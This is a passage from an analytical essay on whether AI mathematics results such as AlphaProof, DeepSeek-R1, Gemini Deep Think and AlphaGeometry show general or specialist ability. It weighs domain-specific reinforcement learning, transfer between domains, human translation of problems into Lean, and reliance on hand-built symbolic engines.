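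3. Training adjusts the weights to make the tactics that worked more likely and the estimates of remaining steps more accurate. Nine tenths of the examples come from the prover's own successes and one tenth from human proofs. Failed attempts are not used.

This loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 more TPU-days, while the earlier training to imitate human proofs took only about 10. Hubert and colleagues call this "domain-specific training", on a scale that is probably beyond most academic groups.

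The results improve with more computing per problem. The table gives the share of problems solved in three sets that the team kept out of the training data.

| Computing per problem | High-school contests (miniF2F) | Past Olympiads, without geometry (formal-imo) | Undergraduate contest (PutnamBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
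| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

More search cannot replace the main training. The final network solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems with 300 steps of search, and networks from early in the training could not reach that level even with far more search.

Within mathematics, the skill also seems to depend on the training data. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, the translation system produced a correct Lean statement for 81% in algebra and 77% in number theory, but only 33% in combinatorics. AlphaProof's results in combinatorics were also far behind those in the other two. Combinatorics may be hard to express and prove in Lean, which would explain both patterns. But if poor practice material is part of the reason, then training on one branch of mathematics did little for even neighbouring branches, and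 we should expect it to do less still for medicine.

### Reasoning models also practise mathematics

AlphaProof fails the criterion, as expected. The difficulty is that reasoning models fail it too. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training in detail.

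They began with a general language model that had learned to predict text and applied RL directly, producing a first version called R1-Zero. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program gives each a reward $r_i$, mainly for whether the final answer is correct, and training compares the answers with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

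Answers with a positive $A_i$, meaning they scored above their group's average, become more likely, and the others become less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. During this training, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

For the full R1 model, the team lists 26,000 prompts in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, along with 66,000 general requests such as creative writing. The mathematics problems go up to International Olympiad level, but the team left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

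On a strict reading of the criterion, DeepSeek-R1 is therefore a specialist in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The same reading would class nearly all reasoning models as specialists, since laboratories routinely train them by RL on mathematics and code. It would also put R1 in the same class as AlphaProof, which, unlike R1, cannot write a letter.

R1's scores still support the reasoning behind the criterion, because the model improved most in the areas where it was trained by RL. After the first round of RL in the full recipe, which concentrated on reasoning, its AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, while its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. The Arena-Hard score reached 92.3% only after the last round, when the team added general requests and a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The team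 did little RL on software engineering because tests of large programs are slow to run, and they report no large improvement over DeepSeek's previous model in that field.

Gemini Deep Think also fails the strict test, because its preparation for the 2025 Olympiad included additional RL with theorem-proving data. The model also received solutions and hints, but these do not count under this criterion because supplying them is not RL. Luong and Lockhart do not report how much of the RL was specific to mathematics or how the model would have scored without it.

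Two months later, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) presents this as building directly on the Olympiad result. This is good evidence that one family of models can reach gold-medal level in two fields, but weaker evidence that training on mathematics produced the programming result, because developers commonly train reasoning models on programming as well.

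An earlier comparison by OpenAI covered only programming. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI gave its o1 model extra RL on programming and used hand-designed strategies to choose which programs to submit. Its later and more general model, o3, reached gold level on the same problems without those strategies, an early sign that a broader model could overtake one prepared for a particular contest. But o3 was also trained with RL on programming, so it would not have met the strict criterion either.

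### Three weaker versions

If almost every reasoning model fails the strict criterion, a weaker version might sort them better. There are at least three candidates, under which a system would still count as a generalist if:

- its developers did no RL on the milestone's own type of problem;
- the RL did not damage other skills or leave them out;
- domain RL was only a small share of the total training.

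Two small models for Olympiad proofs are useful tests because their developers have published how they trained them. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) started from a general reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. The model was first trained to imitate 7,500 proofs by a much larger model, then trained by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 Olympiad problems. Its proofs are in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem and another language model marked the proofs. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of Olympiad-style proof problems, the model's score rose from 20.4% to 40.0%. It reached 56.9% with a scaffold that summarizes several attempts and uses the summaries to guide new ones.

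The second model, SU-01, has 30 billion parameters. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) started from a model that some of them had earlier trained for physics Olympiads. They trained it to imitate 338,000 worked examples in mathematics, science, programming and instruction following, then gave it 200 steps of RL on about 25,000 mathematics and physics problems. SU-01 scored 21 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems in a single pass. When it could repeatedly check and revise its proofs, it scored 35, enough for a gold medal.

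#### No RL on the same type of problem

Both models fail this version on proofs because they were trained to write them. QED-Nano passes on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of Olympiad problems that require only a final answer. Its team did not train it on such questions, yet its score rose from 57.5% to 67.5% during reinforcement learning.

That is real transfer, but between very similar tasks, since finding an answer and proving it draw on much of the same mathematics. We therefore can't use the result to predict performance on contracts. DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite training, with practice on final answers but not on proofs. If it won a medal for proofs, it would pass this version even though it practiced on 26,000 mathematics problems. Whether a system passes depends on how finely we divide mathematics into types, and the same difficulty arises when we count tasks.

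QED-Nano also shows that every version of the criterion overlooks training by imitation. Nearly all the model's improvement on IMO-ProofBench came from imitation, which raised the score from 20.4% to 39.5%. RL added only half a point, although it contributed much more on two other tests and probably helped the model benefit from the scaffold. If the team had stopped before the RL, their model would have scored almost the same on that test with no domain-specific RL of their own. The criterion should therefore cover any concentrated training in the domain, including imitation.

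#### No damage to other skills

This version fits ordinary usage best. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 are almost equally good at AIME, a mathematics test, with scores of 77.9% and 79.8%. On AlpacaEval, which tests everyday requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%. R1-Zero's training had left out such requests, and Guo and colleagues describe its performance in writing and open-domain questions as limited. By this version, R1 is a generalist and R1-Zero is much less of one.

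QED-Nano probably fails. FriendliAI's copy of its model card, the developer's summary of its intended use, calls it "domain-specific" and warns that it will probably produce nonsense if used as a general assistant. But Qu and colleagues report only mathematics scores, so it is unclear how much of the original model's general ability it has lost.

SU-01 is harder to classify. Li and colleagues call their approach "specializable-generalist" and report strong transfer to chemistry and biology, which were not part of the RL. On one set of Olympiad-style science questions, chemistry rose from 57.5% in the starting model to 69.4% in SU-01, while biology fell from 27.5% to 25.0%. The drop in biology means little, because the overall scores imply that biology was a tenth of the test, and the figures fit ten questions with four attempts each, which would make the difference a single answer. The rise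 in chemistry is larger, but the imitation stage included science problems, so RL on mathematics and physics may not be the cause. On a harder set of research questions, the total score rose from 3.3% to 11.7%, with improvement in biology but not chemistry.

These results show that SU-01 kept its ability in science and probably improved it. They do not cover writing, conversation or any profession outside science, so "generalist" here means general across the sciences.

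This version's weakness is that it nearly duplicates the shared-weights criterion, because both require testing the model on many tasks. It adds a comparison with the same model before training, which can reveal whether the training improved the model's ability in mathematics but made it worse at something else. That comparison requires access to both models.

#### A small share of the training

A share sounds objective, but it depends on what we divide by. Mathematics makes up about 18% of the prompts in DeepSeek's table and about a third of those for reasoning. If we count text instead, the share is tiny. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would have been

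$$512 \times (8{,}200 \times 32{,}768 + 2{,}200 \times 65{,}536) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{11}$$

fragments of text, or about 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion that the underlying model processed in pretraining. That figure covers all the subjects, so mathematics would account for less. Yet this small amount of training took AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A small share of training can therefore produce most of a skill. QED-Nano is another example, since its training took only four days on top of a general model that someone else had built. It would easily pass as generalist on a test based on share of training, even though its developers call it domain-specific. Such a test is the least useful of the weaker versions, except in extreme cases such as AlphaProof, which has had almost no training outside mathematics and code.

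### Does training in mathematics carry over?

The strict criterion assumes that RL in one domain does little for others. Researchers can test this by training a model with RL on mathematics alone and measuring its performance in other domains. If the gains carry over widely, domain-specific RL is a poor reason to call a model a specialist.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 published reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields. The training method was the best predictor of whether gains carried over. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by imitating worked solutions often lost some.

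The published models differed in many other ways, so the team ran a controlled experiment. They took a model with 14 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems, either by RL or by imitating a stronger model's solutions. On a test of following instructions, the copy trained by RL stayed at about 70%, while the two that learned by imitation fell from 69% to about 42%.

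*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model, using 5,000 prompts. The table shows results from both experiments for copies whose RL was only on mathematics.

| Experiment | Test | Before RL | After RL on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% |
| Huan and colleagues | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% |
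| Huan and colleagues | Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% |
| Huan and colleagues | Health care (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| Huan and colleagues | Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Yin and colleagues | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Yin and colleagues | Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% |
| Yin and colleagues | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% |

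Programming improved in both experiments. Science improved a good deal in one and not at all in the other. Health care and following instructions, which are closer to what most people use AI for, hardly changed.

Huan and colleagues summarize such results in a transferability index,

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain outside mathematics}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100$$

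and report an index of about 80 for other reasoning tasks after RL. Most of this comes from the planning test. Because the model began at 10.7%, its improvement there counts as a gain of 511%, compared with 35% in science, 37% in programming and 7% in health care. Without the planning test, the index would be about 15. The copies that learned by imitation also jumped to about 69% on that test, which suggests that the original model mainly had trouble giving answers in a usable form.

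The same doubt applies to any experiment that starts from a model with no practice at answering questions. Almost any further training may help such a model respond properly, and this looks like transfer. Yin and colleagues checked for this on one mathematics test and found that only 1.8% of the original model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors. Their check does not rule out the same problem in planning or conversation.

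#### Transfer into mathematics

Yin and colleagues also did the reverse experiment, and its result fits the criterion less well. They trained a copy of the model by reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation, using a reward model instead of an answer key to score the answers. This copy scored 79.2% on MATH500, a set of contest problems, compared with 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics. On the harder AIME problems, the scores were 11.7% and 14.3%.

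So a model can pass the strict criterion and still gain nearly as much in mathematics, at least on problems of moderate difficulty. Both copies were probably learning to make better use of what the original model had learned from text. The reward model may also have favoured correct reasoning without explicit instruction, as Yin and colleagues suggest. Practice in the domain seems to matter more as problems get harder, and milestones usually involve hard problems. But even 14.3% on AIME is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, so the experiment cannot show whether training on conversation could produce a gold medal.

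Training on puzzles can also improve a model's mathematics. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, gave a model with 7 billion parameters further training on logic puzzles and no mathematics problems. The share of a set of hard mathematics problems that it could solve with many attempts rose from 16% to 36%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that RL on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles improved a small model's mathematics, though puzzles helped least. The model's performance on logic and puzzles improved mostly when it was trained on them directly.

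If training in many fields improves a system's mathematics, a good score in mathematics is partly a sign of general improvement, which supports treating it as a milestone. But logic and puzzles seem to need their own training, so mathematics may be unusual, and a reader cannot assume that a good score in another field is also a sign of general improvement.

#### Where the experiments disagree

Studies disagree about which skills help which. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared four domains using calculated guarantees on performance instead of plain scores. Mathematics was the best source of transfer and helped all three others, while training on database queries worsened the guarantee for mathematics. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which RL on mathematics improved performance on logic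 puzzles by 13.35% but reduced it in programming by 3.23%. By contrast, Huan's and Yin's teams both found that programming improved, and *When Domains Interact* found little effect on puzzles. The results evidently depend heavily on the starting model and the test.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) is more cautious than Huan and colleagues. It also finds that RL on mathematics does less damage than imitation, but that gains outside mathematics are limited. Avoiding damage is enough for a generalist to remain one, but a medal in mathematics need not come with progress in other domains.

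The results may be mixed because training teaches both strategy and execution. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) separates strategy, such as keeping track of every condition in a problem, from execution, such as carrying out a long calculation without slips. In its experiments, models trained on artificial tasks were then tested on mathematics. Their preference for working with a problem's structure carried over, but they still needed practice in mathematics to execute accurately. If the same holds for transfer from mathematics to other domains, a model with a medal in mathematics may be better at following a long chain of clauses in a contract, but it would still need training in law to know which of them a court would enforce.

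## Who put the problem into a form the system could work on?

To meet the no-translation criterion, a system must take problems as people normally state them. Gemini Deep Think did so at the 2025 Olympiad, but people had to rewrite each problem in Lean for AlphaProof. This makes AlphaProof narrower in practice, because it can work only on questions that someone has put into Lean, and hardly anyone could do that for a question about a contract or a diagnosis.

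How much the rewriting should count against the silver medal is a separate question, which depends on how hard the rewriting was and how much of the solution it revealed.

### Translating one problem

Problem 1 of the 2024 Olympiad asks contestants to determine all real numbers $\alpha$ such that, for every positive integer $n$, the integer

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \cdots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

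is a multiple of $n$. The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. In Lean, the problem looks roughly like this:

```
def answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem result :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = answer := by
  sorry
```

Each `sorry` marks a gap for the solver to fill, the upper one with a set of numbers and the lower one with a proof that this set is correct. Most of the other symbols reflect the translator's decisions. Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, so the translator adds `0 < n` to get the positive integers. The sum can be negative, so the translator writes `(n : ℤ)` to make Lean treat $n$ as an integer before checking that it divides the sum.

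The answer is the even integers. A careless translator could include it in the statement by writing `{α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}` in place of `answer`. The system would then only have to prove the answer, whereas contestants also had to find it. Joseph Myers calls this "easy mode" in *IMO Lean formalization conventions* and recommends "standard mode", in which the solver has to find everything that a contestant has to find. Myers chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, and had written Lean versions of the non-geometry problems on its shortlist before the contest.

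In standard mode, a solver could copy the set from the question into the gap for the answer, and Lean would accept a one-word proof that the two are equal. Myers therefore wants a person to check that the answer does more than restate the question.

Translators can also change the problem by accident. Myers uses a mock example, labelled as Problem 6 of an Olympiad in 1637, which asks for which $n$ there are positive integers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$. This is Fermat's Last Theorem, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that the answer is 1 and 2. If the translator forgets to write `0 < a`, then $a = 0$ and $b = c = 1$ works for every positive $n$, and the problem becomes trivial. Lean's arithmetic can also cause mistakes, because dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers. One AI system tried a 2001 Olympiad problem using a faulty statement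 that contained this kind of subtraction.

*Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example from 1962, when contestants had to find all $x$ that satisfy an inequality. An easy-mode version supplies the endpoints of the solution and requires only a proof that every solution lies between them. It omits the other half of the problem, which is to prove that every number between the endpoints is a solution.

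### What people did at the 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind agreed in advance that Myers and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers would judge AlphaProof's solutions by the Olympiad's marking rules. As soon as the organizers released the problems, Lean experts began translating the five non-geometry problems into Lean. Lean's mathematical library lacked many of the concepts that Olympiad geometry needs. According to Myers's list, 18 of the 32 geometry problems set from 2006 to 2025 require a definition, such as that of an angle bisector or a convex quadrilateral, that was missing when he compiled the list. AlphaGeometry 2 therefore took the geometry problem, which also had to be in a formal language.

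The team had a machine translator but used people instead after consulting the judges. According to Hubert and colleagues, the judges indicated that they mainly cared whether the system could solve formally stated problems, and much less whether it could translate problems into that form under contest conditions.

The experts' attempts to state Problem 5 in Lean failed on the first day. In this combinatorics problem, a snail tries to cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns on which monsters are hidden, and contestants must find how many attempts it needs to guarantee a crossing. A Lean version has to define what a strategy is. As Myers warns about games in general, the definition must let a strategy depend only on what the player has learned so far. If it lets the snail use the positions of monsters it has not met, the problem becomes trivial because the snail can cross at the first attempt.

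Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof, so the experts left a blank in each statement for one of Gemini's 500 candidate answers. The team had tuned the guessing to include the right answer, even if that meant including many wrong ones. AlphaProof searched for up to ten minutes on each candidate, and the number of wrong ones left afterwards varied widely.

| Problem | Wrong candidates refuted | Wrong candidates left, if all 500 were different |
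|---|---|---|
| 1 (algebra) | 99% | about 5 |
| 2 (number theory) | 98% | about 10 |
| 6 (algebra) | 7% | about 464 |

Many candidates were duplicates, so the real shortlists were shorter. The difference between the problems makes mathematical sense. In Problem 1, a wrong answer usually has a quick counterexample. "All integers", for instance, fails at $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 2$, where the sum is 3. Problem 6 asks for the smallest number $c$ such that a certain expression never takes more than $c$ different values, for any function of a given kind. The answer is 2. The prover has to construct a function that produces two values to refute 1, and prove that no function produces three to refute 3. Each step is a large part of the full solution.

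AlphaProof received statements with a gap for the answer, as Eric Wieser, who worked on the system, confirmed in a Lean community discussion he opened, *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024). Some readers had concluded that people supplied the answers, because the proofs that Google DeepMind published had them filled in. The point came up in the discussion within half an hour. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard replied that the system had worked in "hard mode", the community's usual name for standard mode, and that otherwise he "would have been ripping the claim to shreds".

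AlphaProof's scores on past Olympiads probably do not meet the same standard, because the formal-imo benchmark, Google DeepMind's collection of past Olympiad problems, includes the answers in the problem statements and labels them.

It is unclear how much easier this makes the problems. Liu and colleagues found that language models correctly answered more than 80% of a set of problems, while formal provers could complete fewer than 10% of the proofs. So for a system that includes a good language model, finding the answer is often easier than proving it. Their system divides the work much as Google DeepMind did in 2024. A general model finds the answer in ordinary language and rewrites the statement in easy mode, and a specialist prover then proves it.

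### Could a machine have done the translating?

While the experts worked, the team ran its machine translator on the same problems as a side experiment. It correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. AlphaProof might therefore have earned the same 21 points without any human translation, provided someone had known which of the machine's translations to trust.

That would have been a gamble. On the sample of 50 Olympiad problems, a panel of about three Lean experts judged the translator's first attempt correct 60% of the time overall. At its higher rates in algebra and number theory, the subjects of the three solved problems, the chance of translating all three correctly at the first attempt was

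$$0.813^2 \times 0.769 \approx 0.51$$

or about one in two. Translation by experts protected the score against mistakes that had nothing to do with finding proofs.

Human translation was optional for the problems AlphaProof solved but probably necessary for the two combinatorics problems, which the machine did not manage to translate. AlphaProof solved neither of those, even with the experts' statements, so its medal did not depend on translations that only people could provide. If the difficulty was in expressing combinatorics in Lean, as Scientific American suggested it might be, the system lost points because it needed Lean.

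Experts also contributed earlier, by translating into Lean by hand about 2,500 problems that were used to train the translator. From these, the team built up about 70,000 training examples, partly by having AlphaProof prove that a machine translation was equivalent to a trusted one.

#### How accurate was machine translation?

Other published figures for machine translation need care, because many rely on a language model to judge whether a translation is faithful. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) had people check the output of one translator with a reported accuracy of 97% and found that only about 66% was correct. For a second translator, the figure fell from 98% to about 89%.

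They then paired translation systems with provers and gave credit only for proofs of the original problem. The best combination solved about 36% of miniF2F, a set of 488 contest and textbook problems, although the reported scores were 97% for translation and 69% for proof. Part of the gap came from the benchmark. More than half of its Lean statements differed from the original problems, often because they were easier, and this had inflated the provers' scores. On a corrected version, the best combination solved about 70%, or about 62% when the system also had to find the answers.

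*Mathesis* (2025) compares human and machine translation more directly. On miniF2F, the success rate was 57.6% with human-written statements and 52.4% with machine-written ones. On problems from the Chinese university entrance exam, the machine-written statements did slightly better (11.2% against 10.0%). The human contribution looks small on problems of this kind, although a machine can also raise its score by making a problem easier, as the miniF2F errors show.

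These results suggest that a better criterion is whether a system could have worked from the ordinary text, regardless of who translated it. A generalist is still a generalist if someone gives it a problem in Lean for convenience.

Even then, a pass is only weak evidence of generality. If Google DeepMind had connected its translator to AlphaProof and used the pair on the 2024 Olympiad problems, the combined system would have passed this test on three of them, but it could still only have proved theorems. Failure is more informative, because a system that accepts only Lean cannot attempt most of what people might ask of it.

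### Is stating the problem part of solving it?

Gowers, one of the two judges, noted in a post on X that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, but wrote that the program had done the essential mathematics. Hubert and colleagues defend the translation by comparing it to the practice for human contestants, who can receive the problems in their native language. Contestants may have papers in up to three languages, and a medal is not considered a lesser achievement because the winner read a translation.

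However, a translator into Lean may do a little of the mathematics, whereas a contestant given the paper in French still has all of it to do. Myers accepts that a good Lean statement sometimes departs further from the original than a translation between human languages would, in order to fit the definitions in Lean's library. Liu and colleagues note that the choice of wording can materially change how often provers succeed. At the 2024 Olympiad, the translators also had to fit everything into a single theorem for AlphaProof, which Myers considers artificial. In the snail problem, a contestant would also begin by working out what the snail knows at each stage.

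The objection is stronger in research, because finding the right definitions can be much of the work. Buzzard said in the 2024 discussion that even the statements of the interesting conjectures in his area of number theory were well beyond Lean. A prover that needed its problems stated in Lean could not have attempted those conjectures.

The defence is convincing for the medal itself, because Problems 1, 2 and 6 have short, precise statements that a machine could translate, and the difficulty lay almost entirely in the proofs. It is much less convincing when someone uses the medal to forecast what AI will do elsewhere. Olympiad problems are exact before anyone translates them, whereas a lawyer starts with a client's inexact account of a dispute and can take longer to decide what the question is than to answer it. AlphaProof's medal is no evidence about whether AI can make that decision. Deep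 Think's gold medal is only slightly better evidence, since the problems it read were also stated exactly.

### Lean as input, training ground and final check

According to Google DeepMind (2025), one of the main advances of its gold medal was that the problems no longer had to be translated into a formal language, nor the finished proofs translated back. For a short time, the use of Lean in a milestone was therefore a fairly good sign that a specialist had achieved it.

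General models now write Lean themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model found the proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. The week before, Anthropic had put a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) "hardly caused a stir". Buzzard had been leading a human effort to do the same, partly to give Lean the definitions that number theory needs.

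This is a large change. In 2005, the researchers Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that it took a 40-hour week to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work, which gives

$$166 \times 40 \times 20 = 132{,}800$$

hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper. The factor of 20 is a guess, and 17 hours on a large amount of hardware is hard to compare with hours of human work. A reader's comment on the post put the cost of the computing at one to two million dollars, roughly the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. By that estimate the work became about ten times cheaper, which is still a lot, but far less than the clock times suggest.

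To judge what Lean's presence in a milestone means, a reader needs to know which of three roles it played:

- **Required input.** The system can work on a problem only after someone has put it into Lean. AlphaProof is an example, and such systems still exist. The prover in *Goedel-Architect* (2026) receives a fixed Lean statement and supplies only the proof, and the software discards any change it makes to the statement.
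- **Training ground.** Developers use Lean to check a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, as they did with AlphaProof.
- **Final check.** Someone, or some model, writes a finished proof in Lean so that a computer can verify it. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof mentions Lean only in this role.

Lean bears directly on generality only when the system requires its input in Lean, because that limits what anyone can ask it to do. A model could be trained in Lean for months and still take questions in plain English. Such training is a form of domain-specific RL and belongs under that criterion.

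A final check in Lean is evidence that the result is correct, but it has almost no bearing on how broad the system is. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result. Lean checks have also become a way to claim priority. Computational Complexity describes Lean as a "time-stamp" for theorems that nobody has yet written up properly, and notes that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related equations, held back one result because its verification had not finished. If a general model writes the Lean version, that shows one more thing its weights can do, but the skill is close to programming.

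People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind, because Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. One commenter on the Computational Complexity post thought a wrongly coded statement was a more likely source of error than a bug in Lean. In 2024 the experts wrote the statement before AlphaProof could start, whereas in 2026 they can read it after the model has finished. Someone would have to do this check however general the system was, so needing it should not count against a system under this criterion.

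## How much of the work was done by hand-built symbolic engines?

The last of the four criteria is that a result should not depend on a symbolic engine. The more a result depends on rules written for its domain, the less it shows about what the AI system learned. It also gives less reason to expect similar results in another field, because someone would first have to write rules for that field.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, clearly fails this criterion. It is harder to say by how much, because a learned language model did part of the work.

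### How AlphaGeometry solves a problem

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the system with a problem from school geometry. The task is to prove that if sides AB and AC of triangle ABC are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine starts from AB = AC and applies its rules until it can derive nothing new. It does not reach the conclusion.
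2. The language model reads the problem and proposes an extra point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine resumes. BD equals DC because D is the midpoint, and triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. All three pairs of sides match, so the angles at B and C are equal.

If the engine still can't find a proof, the model proposes another point and the engine tries again, for up to 16 rounds. The proof of Problem 3 from 2015, one of the harder Olympiad problems, used three extra points.

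The engine combines two kinds of reasoning. A deductive database applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" to statements such as "A, B and C lie on one line". An algebraic part handles angles, ratios and distances by turning them into linear equations. Suppose that $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the directions of four lines, and the engine knows that

$$a - b = b - c \quad\text{and}\quad d - c = a - d$$

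Adding the two equations gives $b = d$, so two of the lines are parallel. The engine finds all such consequences by Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations.

AlphaGeometry's language model chooses the extra points, and the symbolic engine makes every deduction. The engine also produced the model's training data. Trinh and colleagues ran it on random diagrams and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Whenever a proof used a point that the conclusion did not mention or depend on, they had an example of a useful extra point. This gave 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of them with extra points. The training data included no human proofs, but people had written the engine that produced it for geometry. The model has 151 million parameters, and its vocabulary of 757 symbols limits it to geometry.

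#### What AlphaGeometry 2 changed

AlphaGeometry accepts problems only in its own formal language, which could express 66% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) raised this to 88% in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* by extending the language to cover moving points, linear equations between angles or distances, and problems that require finding the size of an angle.

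The remaining 12% involve inequalities, three-dimensional figures, non-linear equations, or an unspecified number of points. These do not suit an engine that works mainly with equalities between named points in a plane. For example, a problem about $n$ circles, for any $n$, has no fixed list of points to give the engine.

The team also rewrote the engine. The average time to exhaust its rules fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 on 25 problems it could not solve alone. The engine can now handle two names for the same point, which helps when a proof must show that two constructions meet in one place. The new language models use Gemini's architecture and were trained on about 300 million theorems. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

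AlphaGeometry 2 is less general than its use of Gemini suggests. Chervonyi and colleagues took a Gemini model already trained on mathematical text and trained it further on their geometry data. It solved about as many Olympiad problems as a model of the same size trained only on the geometry data. The Gemini model did suggest somewhat different points to construct, which helped when several models worked together.

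### What remains without the language model

Trinh and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaGeometry on 30 Olympiad problems that its language can express. The table also gives the corresponding figures for AlphaGeometry 2, including its results on a set of 50 that covers all the geometry problems from 2000 to 2024.

| What ran | Solved out of 30 | Solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, writing proofs in ordinary language | 0 | – |
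| Deductive database alone | 7 | – |
| AlphaGeometry's engine (database and algebra) | 14 | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 | – |
| Engine with human-designed heuristics for adding points | 18 | – |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry 2's engine | 15 | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | 42 |

An average gold medallist would solve 25.9 of the 30 problems. The symbolic engine alone solves more than half that many, and half of its score comes from the algebra that Trinh and colleagues added. Using GPT-4, the only generalist in the table, to suggest extra points for the diagrams raised the engine's score by one problem, while using a far smaller model trained for that job raised it by eleven.

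These figures suggest that AlphaGeometry needed a learned model to get from 14 to 25. Later work makes that much less certain.

#### Solvers that learn nothing

Wu's method, an algebraic procedure from the 1970s, gives every point coordinates, turns the problem into polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Trinh and colleagues credited it with solving 10 of the 30 problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 15 in a rerun, although the software used could not express four of the problems. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of those 15. Combined with AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, Wu's method solved 21 on a laptop with five minutes per problem.

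Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) posed the more serious challenge in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. They kept AlphaGeometry's division of labour but replaced the language model with random choice. Their engine solved 15 problems alone, 25 when a program added random points, and 28 when the program chose points using simple heuristics, such as preferring a point where three lines already meet. The version with heuristics also solved the Olympiad's 2024 and 2025 geometry problems in under 20 seconds each. AlphaGeometry 2 had solved the same 2024 problem as part of the silver-medal result, so a program with no neural network could have earned those seven points too.

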